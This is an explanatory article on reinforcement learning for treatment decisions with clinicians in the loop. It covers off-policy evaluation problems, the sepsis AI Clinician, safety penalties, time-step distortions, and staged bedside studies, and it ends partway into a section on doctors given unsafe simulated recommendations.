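# Clinician-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, and why it is rarely used in real time

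## How a treatment policy is learned and where a clinician can act on it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning that trains software to choose a sequence of actions that maximises total reward over time. Much of medicine also involves a sequence of decisions. A doctor sets a drug dose, a ventilator or a radiation plan, watches how the patient responds and adjusts it, and the result that matters, such as survival, may come weeks after the first choice. Researchers have therefore tried RL on sepsis (an infection that leads to organ failure), mechanical ventilation, anaesthesia, insulin dosing and cancer treatment, but little of this work has reached patients. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, found mostly retrospective studies, which learn a treatment rule from one or two hospital databases and go no further than estimating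 from past records how well it would do.

Developers who intend such software for real patients usually keep a clinician "in the loop", which can mean two things. The clinician may give learning feedback, which changes what the software learns, or provide decision oversight, which means accepting, changing or rejecting a single recommendation without changing the software. A doctor who rejects a dangerous dose protects that patient, but the software will recommend the same dose to the next similar patient unless someone uses the rejection in training.

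### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple simulation of a sepsis patient. The agent, the software that chooses or recommends treatment, receives the patient's state, which includes whether the patient has diabetes and the current levels of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. An action is a decision to give or withhold each of three treatments (antibiotics, mechanical ventilation, and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure), so there are eight possible actions. Each treatment can shift certain vital signs with fixed probabilities. The patient goes home once all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, and dies if three or more signs are abnormal. The agent receives a reward of +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies, and no other rewards.

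A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may name a single action ("low pressure, normal oxygen: antibiotics and vasopressors") or give each action a probability. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward expected from taking it in a given state and following the policy afterwards. With rewards of +1 and −1 it translates directly into a chance of survival. If starting a vasopressor now leads to survival 80% of the time, its Q-value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6; if waiting leads to survival 70% of the time, the Q-value of waiting is 0.4, and the agent recommends the drug. In general form:

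Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, starting from state s with action a

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, divided into four-hour steps. At each step the agent chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, and the discount factor γ was 0.95. An average stay lasted 13 steps and 21% of patients died, so the doctors' own policy had a value of roughly 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or about 30, which a learned policy has to beat.

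To learn Q-values from such records, a program adds the reward received at each recorded step to the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state. It fits a model to predict this sum from the current state and action, then repeats the process with the updated model. Each round carries the effect of the final outcome one step further back, until it reaches the first doses of the stay. Tang and Wiens ran up to 50 rounds. The finished policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

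The learned policy depends heavily on how the patient's state is defined. Gottesman and colleagues defined it by assigning each patient's current measurements to one of 100 clusters, learned a policy, and then repeated the procedure with different random starting points for the clustering. The later policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, although the patients and the algorithm were the same.

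### Learning from records and learning on patients

In online learning, the agent updates its policy while the system is in use, based on the observed results of its actions. This requires exploration, which means trying actions whose effects are still uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys trials in which phone-based health programs learn this way, for example when to send someone a prompt. A badly timed prompt annoys the user, who at worst deletes the app. In an intensive care unit, exploration could mean withholding a vasopressor from a patient in shock to learn the effect.

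Researchers who work on serious illness therefore rely mostly on offline RL, which learns a policy from past records without trying new actions on anyone. A hospital can still run the resulting policy in real time. Gazi and colleagues give an example from outside medicine, an agent that beat champion players of the racing simulator *Gran Turismo*. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, then raced it without further learning. A bedside system can likewise give real-time advice from a policy that stopped changing months earlier.

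Learning from records is risky because they contain only what doctors chose to do. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the data linked aggressive treatment to poor outcomes. There were almost no examples of minimal treatment for these patients, so the algorithm could overestimate its value. In another run, they let the agent decide only when to intubate. It recommended intubation noticeably more often than the clinicians had, because it had no other treatment to choose. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

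Newer algorithms such as conservative Q-learning lower the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data, which makes the first kind of error less likely. They do not correct for confounding, where a factor such as illness severity influences both the treatment and the outcome. Zhao warns against treating an algorithm's statistical caution as proof of clinical safety.

### Judging a policy that nobody has tried

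Before anyone uses a new policy, its developers want to know how patients would have fared under it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records that other decision-makers, usually doctors, produced. The classic method is importance weighting. It counts a patient's outcome more heavily when the new policy would have been likely to make the same choices as the doctors, and less heavily when it would have been unlikely to. The weight is a product with one factor for each decision:

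weight = (new policy's probability of action 1 ÷ doctors' probability of action 1) × (the same ratio for action 2) × …

The policy's estimated value is the average, over all patients, of weight times total reward. Suppose doctors gave a drug with probability 0.2 and the new policy gives it with probability 0.8. After one decision, a patient who received the drug has a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. After five decisions, a patient who received it every time has a weight of 4⁵ = 1,024, and one who never received it has a weight of (0.2 ÷ 0.8)⁵, about one thousandth.

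Among 10,000 patients with five decisions each, only about three will have received the drug all five times, yet those three carry about a third of the total weight. Another 64 or so will have received it four times, and they carry about 41%. Together, fewer than 70 patients carry almost three quarters of the weight. With rewards of +1 for survival and −1 for death, whether a single patient with weight 1,024 survives or dies changes the estimated survival rate by ten percentage points. The variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the number of decisions, a problem that *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) calls the "curse of horizon".

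If the new policy always recommends a single action, one disagreement with the doctors sets a patient's weight to zero. Of the 3,855 test patients in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, an average of 25 had a nonzero weight, and their stays were unusually short, at 3.7 steps compared with the average of 13. One version of the method ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because it retained only patients who were well enough to need no treatment. A larger database does not solve this problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated a policy for clot-preventing drugs on 44,894 Korean stroke patients with only two decision points each. After weighting, the data held as much information as data from about 94 patients, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

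*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) introduced fitted Q-evaluation, which does not use weights. It fits a model to predict, from each recorded state and action, the reward that followed plus the model's previous estimate for the next state, assuming the new policy makes every later choice. After many rounds of fitting, the average prediction over the patients' starting states is the estimated value of the policy.

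Tang and Wiens used simulated patients, so they could compare each method's ranking of 96 candidate policies with the true ranking. Fitted Q-evaluation reached a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.74 for importance weighting, but required much more computation. Ranking the policies by the Q-values the agents learned in training gave a correlation below 0.3.

However, their simulated patients were treated at random, whereas in Rhee's registry severity influenced who received which treatment. Fitted Q-evaluation first gave the learned policy an advantage of 0.0101 over the doctors (p = 0.0002), only about 6% of one point on a seven-level disability scale. When Rhee subtracted the part of the reward that the patient's condition at admission could predict, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correction may also have removed some real benefit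 (up to 27%, by Rhee's estimate), and these hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left little to improve. Even so, the highly significant result from the better of the two methods had mostly reflected how ill the patients were at admission.

### Where a clinician can enter

Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, divide the life of an agent into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and they describe work for people in all four phases. For treatment decisions the main points of entry are these:

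| Point of entry | What the clinician does | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Treats patients, whose records become the agent's examples | Learning feedback |
| Design of the reward | Decides which results count, and how much | Learning feedback |
| Comparisons | Judges which of two treatments or plans is better, so that a model can learn the preference | Learning feedback |
| Choice among recommendations | Picks one of several options on offer | Decision oversight |
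| Override | Does something other than what the system recommended | Decision oversight, unless developers retrain on it |
| Approval | Signs off a recommendation or plan before it takes effect | Decision oversight |
| Judgement of a finished policy | Reviews the agent's behaviour over many cases | Evaluation; learning feedback only if developers revise the agent in response |

Demonstrations are a limited form of learning feedback in offline RL. The doctors whose decisions are in the database shaped the policy, but most of them never knew it, and none of them was responding to the agent's recommendations.

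Reward design gives clinicians more control, but it is harder than it looks. Deaths are too rare to guide individual choices well, and a reward for short hospital stays can favour discharging patients too early. Zhao adds that developers should build absolute prohibitions into the system as rules. If a forbidden action only carries a large penalty, the learned policy can still include it when rewards elsewhere outweigh the penalty.

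Giving clinicians several recommendations to choose from also helps with evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues point out that a policy that gives some probability to more than one action matches the treatment of far more recorded patients, so fewer weights fall to zero.

Decision oversight and learning feedback are easiest to confuse when a clinician overrides the agent. An override is oversight when it happens, but it becomes learning feedback only if it is later used for training, and hospitals may log every override without ever using the log that way. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) proposes a framework for chronic disease in which overrides would serve both purposes. An outer loop uses accumulated overrides to update estimates of, among other things, the clinicians' capability. An inner loop then trains the agent with those estimates, which affect how much weight each recorded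 step gets.

Besides reviewing a finished policy's recommendations, clinicians can help estimate how good the policy is by judging what would probably have happened to patients under treatments they did not receive. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) proposes adding these expert annotations to past records, where they fill gaps in the data and make the estimate more stable. Because experts' time is expensive, the paper recommends this step only for policies that have already passed every check on past data. It leaves the quality of real experts' annotations to future experiments. *CANDOR* (2024) addresses the risk that the experts will sometimes be wrong. It compares several ways of combining their annotations with a fitted model and identifies one that gains coverage without compounding the experts' errors. In both methods, the annotations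 change the estimate of how good the policy is but not the policy itself.

Oversight changes the treatment that patients receive, and Zhao argues that studies should therefore evaluate the joint policy of human and software. In the earlier example, the agent gave the drug with probability 0.8 and doctors with probability 0.2. If doctors follow the agent in half of all cases, chosen at random, patients receive the drug with probability 0.5, so an estimate of survival under the agent's policy does not apply to them. In practice doctors do not choose at random which advice to follow, so only a study of doctors using the system can measure the joint policy.

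### A radiotherapy course, and the time each decision allows

A course of external-beam radiotherapy starts with imaging. Staff take a CT scan, and sometimes other scans, while the patient lies in the treatment position, often held still by a mould or mask. A radiation oncologist outlines the tumour and reviews or draws the outlines of nearby organs that the beam should spare, then prescribes a dose in gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation. A planner uses software to find beam directions, shapes and strengths that deliver this dose to the tumour while limiting the dose to those organs. The oncologist approves the plan and a physicist checks it. *Longitudinal evaluation of workflow optimization in radiotherapy* tracks nine time points between opening the patient's record and the first treatment, four of which are the submission or approval of a review. The whole process usually takes several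 hours to days, according to *Initial experience of clinical implementation of an Online Simulation‐free CBCT‐based Adaptive Radiotherapy*. *Clinical experience with a same‐day simulation and treatment program* describes a clinic that completes it in one day by scanning at 8 am, allowing about three and a half hours for planning and aiming to finish the physics check by 3.30 pm. The machine then delivers the dose in sessions called fractions, usually one a day from Monday to Friday. According to the National Cancer Institute's *External Beam Radiation Therapy for Cancer*, a typical visit lasts 30 to 60 minutes, with the beam on for only 1 to 5 minutes.

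How much a clinician can contribute depends heavily on the time available. A decision to change the radiation dose midway through a course comes once in several weeks, so a team can compare alternatives and consult colleagues. Fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis come up every few hours, which gives a doctor time to consider a recommendation and refuse it. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff have only minutes, because they remake the plan from the day's images while the patient lies on the treatment couch. *Real-Time AI-Based Radiotherapy Planning for Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma* describes such a session, with imaging, automatic outlining, automatic planning, a physician's review and delivery in one visit. Steering a beam to follow a tumour that moves with each breath requires corrections in less than a second. Clinicians can't approve each correction, so they have to set limits in advance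 and keep the power to stop the machine.

The delay before an outcome appears also limits learning. A glucose reading shows within hours whether an insulin dose was about right. Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis records include deaths up to 90 days after admission to intensive care, and Rhee's stroke outcomes came after three months or a year. An agent that issued a recommendation every minute would still have to wait that long to learn from the outcome that matters. Its developers could let it learn from a quicker measure instead, such as blood pressure, but changes in that measure may not match changes in survival.

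## Sepsis drug dosing with the AI Clinician

Sepsis can lower a patient's blood pressure so far that the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. They give intravenous fluids until these no longer help, then start vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still debated.

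Researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician in 2018 as an attempt to learn that balance from hospital records. Most later work on RL for sepsis copied its set-up, and its developers planned to bring it into use at the bedside.

### How the agent learned its doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained the agent on MIMIC-III, an anonymised database of intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* gives the number of training patients as 17,083. Wighton's announcement for the university, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, gave a figure of 96,000, but most of those patients came from a second database that the team used to test the finished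 policy.

The team described each patient by 48 variables, including age, vital signs and existing illnesses, and divided each stay into four-hour blocks. A clustering program assigned each block to one of 750 groups of similar patients, which served as the patient's state. The team classified the treatment in each block as one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels, as in Gottesman and colleagues' study.

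Next, for each state and action, the team used the records to estimate a patient's probability of moving to each other state, surviving or dying. Policy iteration turned these probabilities into a policy. It computes the Q-value of every action under the current policy, changes the policy to choose the action with the highest Q-value in each state, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The only reward came at the end. Komorowski and colleagues used a scale from −100 to +100, where a higher value meant a better chance of being alive after 90 days.

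A table of 750 states and 25 actions has 18,750 entries. The 17,083 patients' stays averaged 14.4 blocks, which gives about 246,000 examples, or 13 per entry on average, with far fewer for treatments that doctors seldom chose. The team therefore let the agent pick only actions that doctors had taken fairly often. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reported that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 where they had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

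The reply also describes a check on the model of how patients change, in which the team simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' own policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average length of stay also matched closely. The check shows that the model reproduces these outcomes under the treatment it was built from, but it can't show that the model is right about a policy doctors did not follow.

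Doctors in Boston supplied the demonstrations for this agent, and clinicians on the research team helped choose its reward. Critics wanted the agent to aim for short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that in several trials, treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had worsened long-term survival, and that doctors often give too much fluid to make such numbers look better. The drawback of their choice is that the agent receives only one signal for a stay of about 14 decisions, and has to learn from it which decisions mattered.

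### Why matching doses do not show benefit

The 2018 paper's best-known result was that, in the second database, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses the agent would have recommended. When the doses differed, doctors had on average given more fluid and less vasopressor than the agent recommended. Aldo Faisal, one of the senior authors, said in the announcement that patients whose treatment matched "had a better chance of survival".

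That accurately describes the records, but it does not show that more agreement with the agent would save lives, because severity of illness confounds the comparison. Suppose a state contains 100 mildly ill patients, of whom 10% die, and 100 severely ill patients, of whom 50% die, and the dose does not affect mortality in either group. The agent recommends a low dose for every patient in the state. Doctors give the low dose to 90 of the mildly ill patients and 20 of the severely ill ones, and a high dose to the rest.

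| | Mildly ill | Severely ill | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose matched the agent's | 90 | 20 | 19 of 110 | 17% |
| Dose did not match | 10 | 80 | 41 of 90 | 46% |

Matching appears to cut mortality by almost two thirds, although the dose has no effect. Sorting patients into 750 states makes those within a state more alike, but each state still covers more than 300 blocks of treatment on average. Doctors also act on information that databases don't record, such as how a patient looks.

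The paper's other evidence was an off-policy estimate, made with a form of importance weighting, that the agent's policy had a higher value than the doctors'. In 2019, critics led by Russell Jeter built their own version of the agent and found that a policy of giving no drugs to anyone also scored higher than the doctors' policy in most runs. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method keeps only the healthiest patients when it evaluates a no-drug policy, as Gottesman and colleagues had also found. They argued that their own agent could not have benefited in this way because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This does show that the agent had not simply learned to withhold treatment. But by their own account, the method can give a dangerous policy a high score by keeping healthier patients, and a policy that recommends drugs could still gain from a milder form of the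 same bias.

It is also unclear how much a program can learn from the records. *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, a 2024 workshop paper, tested whether a model could predict changes in the severity of sepsis better when its input included the treatment doctors had given. In preliminary results, this made no significant difference. The paper suggests that the treatments and outcomes in the data may vary too little for a program to learn what each treatment does. It adds that studies with clinicians have often found the recommendations of reinforcement learning agents to be spurious, despite good scores on past data.

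A partial remedy is to add expert annotations to the records, as Tang and Wiens proposed in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling* (2023). In the example above, an expert who read the notes of the 80 severely ill patients on a high dose might judge that half of them would have died on a low dose too. If experts judge every patient on a high dose correctly, the estimated mortality under the agent's policy rises from 17% to 30%, the same as in the whole group, and the agent's apparent advantage disappears. However, sepsis specialists disagree about these doses, so some of their judgements would be wrong. *CANDOR* (2024) addressed this problem.

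### Penalties for unsafe doses

The 2018 agent had no fixed rule to stop it from recommending an obviously dangerous dose. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Yan Jia, a safety researcher there, identified this as a hazard. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tried to reduce the danger by changing the reward. The clinicians on the team could name some doses that were clearly too high or too low, though they couldn't say what the ideal dose was for each patient. They defined four unsafe decisions. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

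| Unsafe decision | Patient's condition | How often doctors took the decision in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid (at most 20 mL an hour) | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 53.7% of 29,089 data points |
| Highest vasopressor dose | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| No fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | 54% of 661 |
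| Highest fluid dose (over 240 mL an hour) | Normal blood pressure, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, central venous pressure of 15 or more | 37.4% of 9,409 |

The team subtracted 30 points from the reward wherever a doctor in the training records had made one of these decisions, then retrained the agent. The penalty lowers the Q-value of that action in that state. Because Q-values include expected later rewards, the penalty also lowers the value of earlier actions that tend to lead to such decisions. The team found by trial and error that a penalty of 30 was needed to change the policy.

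Doctors made unsafe decisions at 21,489 of the 984,269 data points. The original agent would have made them at 20,079 and the retrained agent at 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors and 6% fewer than the original agent. The retrained agent recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably because the penalties discouraged it from leaving low blood pressure untreated.

This is learning feedback. A few clinicians stated what they considered dangerous, and their judgement changed the policy for every later patient.

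The effect was small, however, partly because of the size of the penalty. If the scale from 2018 still applied, survival and death were 200 points apart, so a penalty of 30 was equivalent to 15 percentage points in the chance of survival. The agent would still recommend an "unsafe" dose whenever it estimated that the dose would improve the chance of survival by more than that. Writing absolute prohibitions into the system as rules, as Zhao advised, would have removed all 18,929 decisions.

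A complete ban would also have blocked some decisions that were right for the patient. Festor and colleagues trained a second model to predict when doctors would act unsafely by these definitions. Patients whose low blood pressure was left untreated tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation), and their doctors may have judged that they could tolerate it. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure. A few others were probably dying, and their doctors had stopped active treatment. The definitions therefore label some careful decisions as unsafe, and the retrained agent learned from those labels too.

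Festor and colleagues concluded that the penalties made the agent safer without harming its performance. They based the claim about performance on off-policy evaluation, which gave a value of 99.5 to the original agent, 90 to the retrained agent and 0 to the doctors. The retrained agent's score had to drop somewhat because its reward now included penalties. But all three values are hard to believe. On a scale from −100 to +100, a value of 0 means that half of the doctors' patients died, whereas the mortality in the 2018 data was 22.5%. A value of 99.5 means that almost every patient would survive under the original agent. The count of unsafe recommendations is much better evidence because it doesn't require guessing what would have happened to patients. Festor and colleagues did not assess whether patients did better after safe decisions than after unsafe ones.

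### What fixed time steps do to the records

Doctors measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most RL programs expect one state and one action per step. The AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski and colleagues, therefore combined each patient's data into four-hour steps, and others followed them. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 studies of RL for sepsis, ten of which used only four-hour steps. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues called four hours "quite coarse" and explained it as a compromise between the data available and the need to follow rapid changes.

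Averaging measurements over a four-hour block hides the order of events within it. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 50 from 8 am to 9 am, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 9 am, and the pressure is then 75 until noon. The average for the block is about 69. If a program pairs this average with the vasopressor, the doctor appears to have given the drug to a patient with adequate blood pressure, even though three of the four hours averaged came after the drug had started to work. At the bedside, the agent would have to decide at 9 am, when the only pressure available was 50.

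The usual correction is to pair each action with measurements from the previous block, so that nothing measured after the treatment can enter the state, but this creates a different error. If the patient's pressure was 70 between 4 am and 8 am, the program now pairs the vasopressor with a pressure of 70 and treats the average of 69 as its result. That average includes the fall to 50 that prompted the drug, so the drug seems to have done nothing, although it raised the pressure from 50 to 75.

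In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) measured how often this reversal happens. They studied insulin rather than sepsis drugs because the trigger for a change of insulin dose is easy to identify. Among 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, they found 39,342 cases in which doctors or nurses raised the dose after a high glucose reading, typically 14 minutes later, and 2,049 in which staff lowered or stopped the insulin after a low reading, typically within 8 minutes. Cutting the records into blocks reversed cause and effect in more than 70% of these cases, and wider blocks reversed more. This is about what one would expect, since two events 14 minutes apart fall within the same one-hour block about 77% of the time and the same four-hour block about 94% of the time. Averaging also hid many episodes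 of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate dose changes into one.

To test whether this matters for patients, Frost and colleagues ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the underlying simulator as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. The researchers changed it so that the time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to two hours. They first trained an agent in the simulator to a good but imperfect standard, to stand in for a competent doctor. They then used its decisions in place of hospital records as the data for offline RL.

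The researchers prepared versions of these records with the original timing, in ten-minute steps, and in two-hour and four-hour blocks. They trained three algorithms on each version, one that imitates the recorded doctor and two that try to improve on the doctor, and repeated every training run 50 times. Then they had the trained agents treat virtual patients that were not used in training.

With the original timing, both algorithms designed to improve on the stand-in doctor did so. With four-hour blocks, every agent did worse than the doctor, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original timing. Fitted Q-evaluation on the two-hour and four-hour records predicted that agents would score 1.5 to 3 times as well as the doctor, but they only equalled the doctor or did worse. The evaluation used records with the same distortions as the training data, so it could not detect the harm those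 distortions caused. A hospital that relied on this evaluation might have started a trial of an agent that was worse than its own doctors.

Ten-minute steps avoided the reversals, and evaluation on those records was reasonably accurate, but most of the agents still failed to outperform the doctor. When a doctor sets an infusion and leaves it for two hours, ten-minute steps turn that one decision into twelve. The agent learns to choose doses as if it could correct them every ten minutes. If the next chance comes much later, a dose meant to be brief continues for too long.

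Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural times and changing the mathematics to suit them. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, had made a similar case four years earlier. In a semi-Markov model, an action can last for any length of time, and the program discounts later rewards by the time that has actually passed:

target for Q(s, a) = reward during the interval + γ^Δt × value of the next state

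Here Δt is the time until the next decision. With γ = 0.99 for each ten-minute step, the next state's value is multiplied by 0.99 if the next decision comes after ten minutes, and by 0.99¹², or about 0.89, if it comes after two hours. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in healthcare and found that only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times, while 43 had converted their data to regular intervals.

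The simulation probably misstates the size of the effect for sepsis. Its patients had only a few measurements, so each one lost to averaging mattered more. It also spaced decisions at random, whereas doctors return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. This could increase the distortion, because the most important decisions would be the most likely to fall within a single block.

Sun and Tang tested the effect of step length in sepsis treatment. They divided the records of 18,377 intensive-care stays into steps of one, two, four and eight hours. At each length they used the same 25 dose combinations, adjusted for time, and paired each action with earlier measurements. They trained policies at each step length and tested every policy at all four lengths. Survival earned 100 points and death earned none, so a policy's value can be read as the percentage of patients who survive. The doctors'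 treatment decisions had a value of 94.09.

On one-hour test data, the policy learned from two-hour steps scored 96.26 and the one learned from eight-hour steps scored 93.33. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and after weighting, the test set of roughly 2,750 stays held as much information as about 50 stays. On four-hour data, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. This version of the algorithm used a fixed estimate of how doctors behave, and its most stable policies came from steps of one or two hours. The pattern changed when Sun and Tang replaced that estimate with a neural network.

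The advantage of shorter steps is therefore uncertain in these data, and shorter steps also make a policy harder to evaluate. A stay contains eight times as many decisions with one-hour steps as with eight-hour steps, which makes the weights more extreme. Sun and Tang also had to test their policies on records divided into blocks, the kind of evaluation that gave Frost and colleagues misleading results in the simulator. They note that the learned policies differ substantially from what doctors do, which may limit their clinical use.

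### Moving to other hospitals and to the emergency department

The agent was trained on Boston patients from 2001 to 2012, and patients, treatment habits and equipment may differ elsewhere. Records also vary. In their second database, which covered many American hospitals, Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different text labels for prescriptions of a single vasopressor, norepinephrine. They had to exclude the many hospitals that did not record the flow rates of their infusion pumps, so they tested the agent only on the hospitals with the most complete records. A hospital without pump data could not run the agent as designed, because the agent would have no data on the dose the patient was already receiving.

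Doctors make many of the crucial early decisions about sepsis in the emergency department, but the records there may not be detailed enough for the AI Clinician. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used the agent to examine whether emergency department data can support this kind of model. The agent's design suggests two difficulties. It identifies a patient's state from 48 variables, and staff may have measured only a few of them for someone who has just arrived. Its four-hour step could also cover all of the first treatment, including the decision to start a vasopressor, so the doctor would have made the choices the agent was supposed to inform before the first step ended.

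### From shadow mode to the bedside

Few agents of this kind are tested on patients. Of the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review, 45 relied only on past records, two used simulators and three included a prospective trial on people. In 2019 the AI Clinician's developers said it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients and needed prospective testing before any clinical use. They planned to move toward bedside use in stages, starting with simulation studies with doctors.

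The next stage was a study called XP1. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* records an ethics committee's opinion from January 2022 and describes a plan to run the system in shadow mode in two National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. In shadow mode, a system processes live or recent patient data without influencing care. The doctors on duty would not see its recommendations, so researchers could compare the doses it suggested with those patients received. According to the registry entry for the next study, the XP1 team showed batches of patient data, with names removed, to off-duty intensive-care doctors. The work also let the team connect the software to live hospital records and check its safety on current British patients.

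Shadow mode can safely reveal absurd recommendations and missing data, but it cannot show whether the agent's doses are better, because no patient receives them. If the agent suggests more vasopressor than the doctor gives, the study records only what happened after the smaller dose, as the Boston database did.

The next study, XP2, would show the recommendations to the doctors treating the patients. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry, describes a system that runs in real time on dedicated bedside computers in four intensive care units, three at Imperial College Healthcare and one at University College London Hospitals. The target is 64 participants. The patients are adults within 24 hours of sepsis onset who are due to receive full treatment and whom doctors expect to survive more than a day. Only experienced intensive-care doctors can take part, and studies with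 nurses are planned for later.

Each time doctors consult the system, they answer these questions:

- Does the suggested dose seem appropriate, too high or too low?
- Will you change your prescription because of it?
- Would you intervene if the system were about to give this dose automatically?

The third question distinguishes ordinary disagreement from alarm. One doctor might prefer slightly less fluid than the agent suggests but see no reason to stop it, while another might find a dose too dangerous to allow. The second question concerns the effect on care. If doctors often answer yes, patients will be treated according to a mixture of the agent's policy and the doctors' own, and nobody has evaluated that mixture on past records.

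This is all decision oversight, because the entry describes no plan to retrain the agent on the doctors' answers. The developers could later turn those answers into penalties, as Festor and colleagues did with their four definitions. Doctors' verdicts on individual doses would cover many more situations than four rules, but they would also conflict more often.

XP2 is a feasibility study. The researchers will mainly measure how many suitable patients the system identifies each week, how often it fails to respond, how long it takes and what share of the necessary data is available around the clock. They will also record the doses that patients receive, but the listed outcomes do not include survival. The developers plan to measure survival in a large randomised trial, which is the first step in this sequence that could show whether patients benefit. In May 2026 MedPath still listed XP2 as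 not yet recruiting.

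## Doctors facing unsafe recommendations in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Imperial College London in which 38 intensive-care doctors worked in a simulated ward and were deliberately given some dangerous recommendations. These doctors had already answered the last of XP2's three questions, which is whether they would stop a dose that the system was about to give by itself. The experiment tests only decision oversight, because the researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves and no agent learned from the doctors' answers.

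### The mannequin, the nurse and the doses

Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. The room held a mannequin that the doctor could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a large screen for the AI's advice. A member of the research team played the bedside nurse and gave only standard answers. The doctor assessed the patient, chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline (a vasopressor, also called norepinephrine) for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a second opinion. The screen then showed the recommendation, and the doctor answered the same questions again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended dose if the system were about to give it automatically.

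The researchers told the doctors that the system had performed well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe, to establish some trust. "Unsafe" meant an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both treatments. Three of the six patients show the range:

| Patient | Safe recommendation | Unsafe recommendation |
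|---|---|---|
| Man of 50 with pneumonia, very low blood pressure and little fluid so far | Fluid 900 ml/h, no noradrenaline | Fluid 40 ml/h, no noradrenaline |
| Woman of 84 with a urinary infection, blood pressure still low after several litres of fluid | Fluid 70 ml/h, noradrenaline 0.09 micrograms/kg/min | Fluid 5 ml/h, noradrenaline 0.75 |
| Woman of 33 with infected, leaking heart valves | Fluid 30 ml/h, noradrenaline 0.02 | Fluid 278 ml/h, noradrenaline 0.47 |

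The first unsafe dose would practically amount to stopping treatment. The third would make a failing heart pump against more resistance and push more fluid into the patient's lungs.

### How much unsafe advice got through

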